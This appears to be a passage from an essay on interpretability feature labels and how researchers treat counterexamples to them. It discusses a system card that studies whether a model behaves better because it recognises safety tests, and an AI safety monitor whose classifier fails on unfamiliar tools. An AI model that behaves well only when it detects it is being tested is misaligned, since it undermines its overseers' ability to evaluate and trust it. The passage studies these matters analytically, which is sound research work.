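The labels are more useful to an auditor for Gemma than for GPT-OSS. Tatsat and Shater write that the strongest features for predicting risk emphasise authentication, accounts and credentials. All five features they list for Gemma do, but only one of the five for GPT-OSS is about passwords. Another is labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would not help an auditor understand why the monitor had blocked an email.

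*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* observes that Anthropic's later work on steering describes feature labels more cautiously than its earlier posts did. The paper also criticizes how researchers tend to present their most interpretable features, which leaves readers unable to judge how many other features have labels that don't fit.

### Labelled features in a system card

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports tests of the new model, Anthropic used labelled features as evidence about the model's behaviour. The company wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Its researchers compared features at different stages of training and found that some with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" had become more active on these tests. When they suppressed internal representations of this kind,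 the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

The researchers used the labels to form a hypothesis, then tested part of it by suppressing the representations. The result supports the claim that these representations affect how the model behaves in tests. It doesn't show that "recognises a test" is a better description than "notices suspicious content", since a model that grew more careful around anything suspicious might produce the same result. Researchers could distinguish the two by using realistic tests with nothing suspicious in them, and suspicious material that is plainly not a test.

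### Wishful mnemonics

Computer scientists have long worried about names that suggest more than anyone has shown. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove, and may mislead himself more than anyone else. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" and see whether he could convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding.

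Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extends the complaint to the names of tests. When machines outscored people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark, headlines announced that computers were better at reading, although the benchmark tested only a narrow version of the skill. Mitchell argues that such words, even if experts use them only as shorthand, mislead the public and can also influence how the experts themselves think.

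Direction of fit helps explain what goes wrong with the name "UNDERSTAND". If the name records what the programmer hopes to build, he should change the program until it matches. The name becomes misleading when he or his readers take it as a description of what the program already does.

Feature labels are less exposed to this problem, because labellers usually write them after training and from evidence. But labelling can still start from a hope about what the features will be like. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals (2025)*, which studies small trained additions to a language model, tells its labelling model that features "should have a clear, singular explanation and should be monosemantic" (respond to one kind of thing). This instruction does not make the features any simpler. The same prompt partly makes up for this by asking the labeller to rate each feature as clear,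 as broad or noisy, or as responsive to several things, so the labeller can report features that do not fit the description.

McDermott's advice is easy to follow with features because each already has a number. Researchers can replace the label with the number and check which of their conclusions are still supported. In the system card, the evidence still supports the conclusion that suppressing these features made the model misbehave more often in some cases, but not that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests. In Tatsat and Shater's monitor, the classifiers are just as accurate without the labels, but the explanation that an alert was about passwords needs separate evidence for that label.

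### What people do after a counterexample

Suppose a researcher finds that D is active on a statute. She can revise the label "legal contracts", keep it as a name, or change the system, for example by raising the threshold for an alert or training another dictionary. Her choice is a rough test of how she was using the label. (This test is a proposal made here, not an established method.)

Zierstek and colleagues treated their labels as descriptions and revised them, keeping a feature's name only while its activity and later tests supported it. In one test, they measured how far each feature raised the model's preference for one next word over another. A feature that they associated with investigations raised the preference for "secret" over "ordinary" by 0.46, but it also raised the preference for "romance" over "conspiracy" by 0.74. Only 44% of its tests supported the expected word. They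 gave it a "deliberately softer" name, about secret or uncanny investigation. They settled on "generic archetype paragraph mode" for a family of features that had seemed to concern strategy, survival or alliances.

Repeatedly softening a label, though, makes it predict less. The label "conspiracy" predicts that the feature will favour "conspiracy" over "romance", while a label that allows for mixed results predicts much less. After enough softening, a label only identifies the feature, without predicting how it will behave.

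The response to a faulty alert is different. Tatsat and Shater's risk classifier for GPT-OSS agreed with the expected answers 46.6% of the time on tools absent from its training data, compared with 90.3% on familiar ones. In one trading task, it rated a simple account lookup as high-risk. They attribute the drop partly to how they sorted the new tools into risk levels. Renaming the password feature would not have reduced the number of false alarms, and they advise recalibrating the monitor's thresholds for new tools.

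The test works best when people give their reasons. An editor who changes "legal contracts" to "legal documents" because D is active on statutes is using the label as a description. If she changes it because another feature has the same label, she is using it as a name. If she changes the wording of an alert because clerks kept sending the lawyers the wrong papers, she is using the wording as an instruction. An editor's decision to keep a label is harder to interpret, since she may know it is wrong but not have time to fix it. For most of the millions of labels that language models have written, probably nobody has looked for a counterexample.
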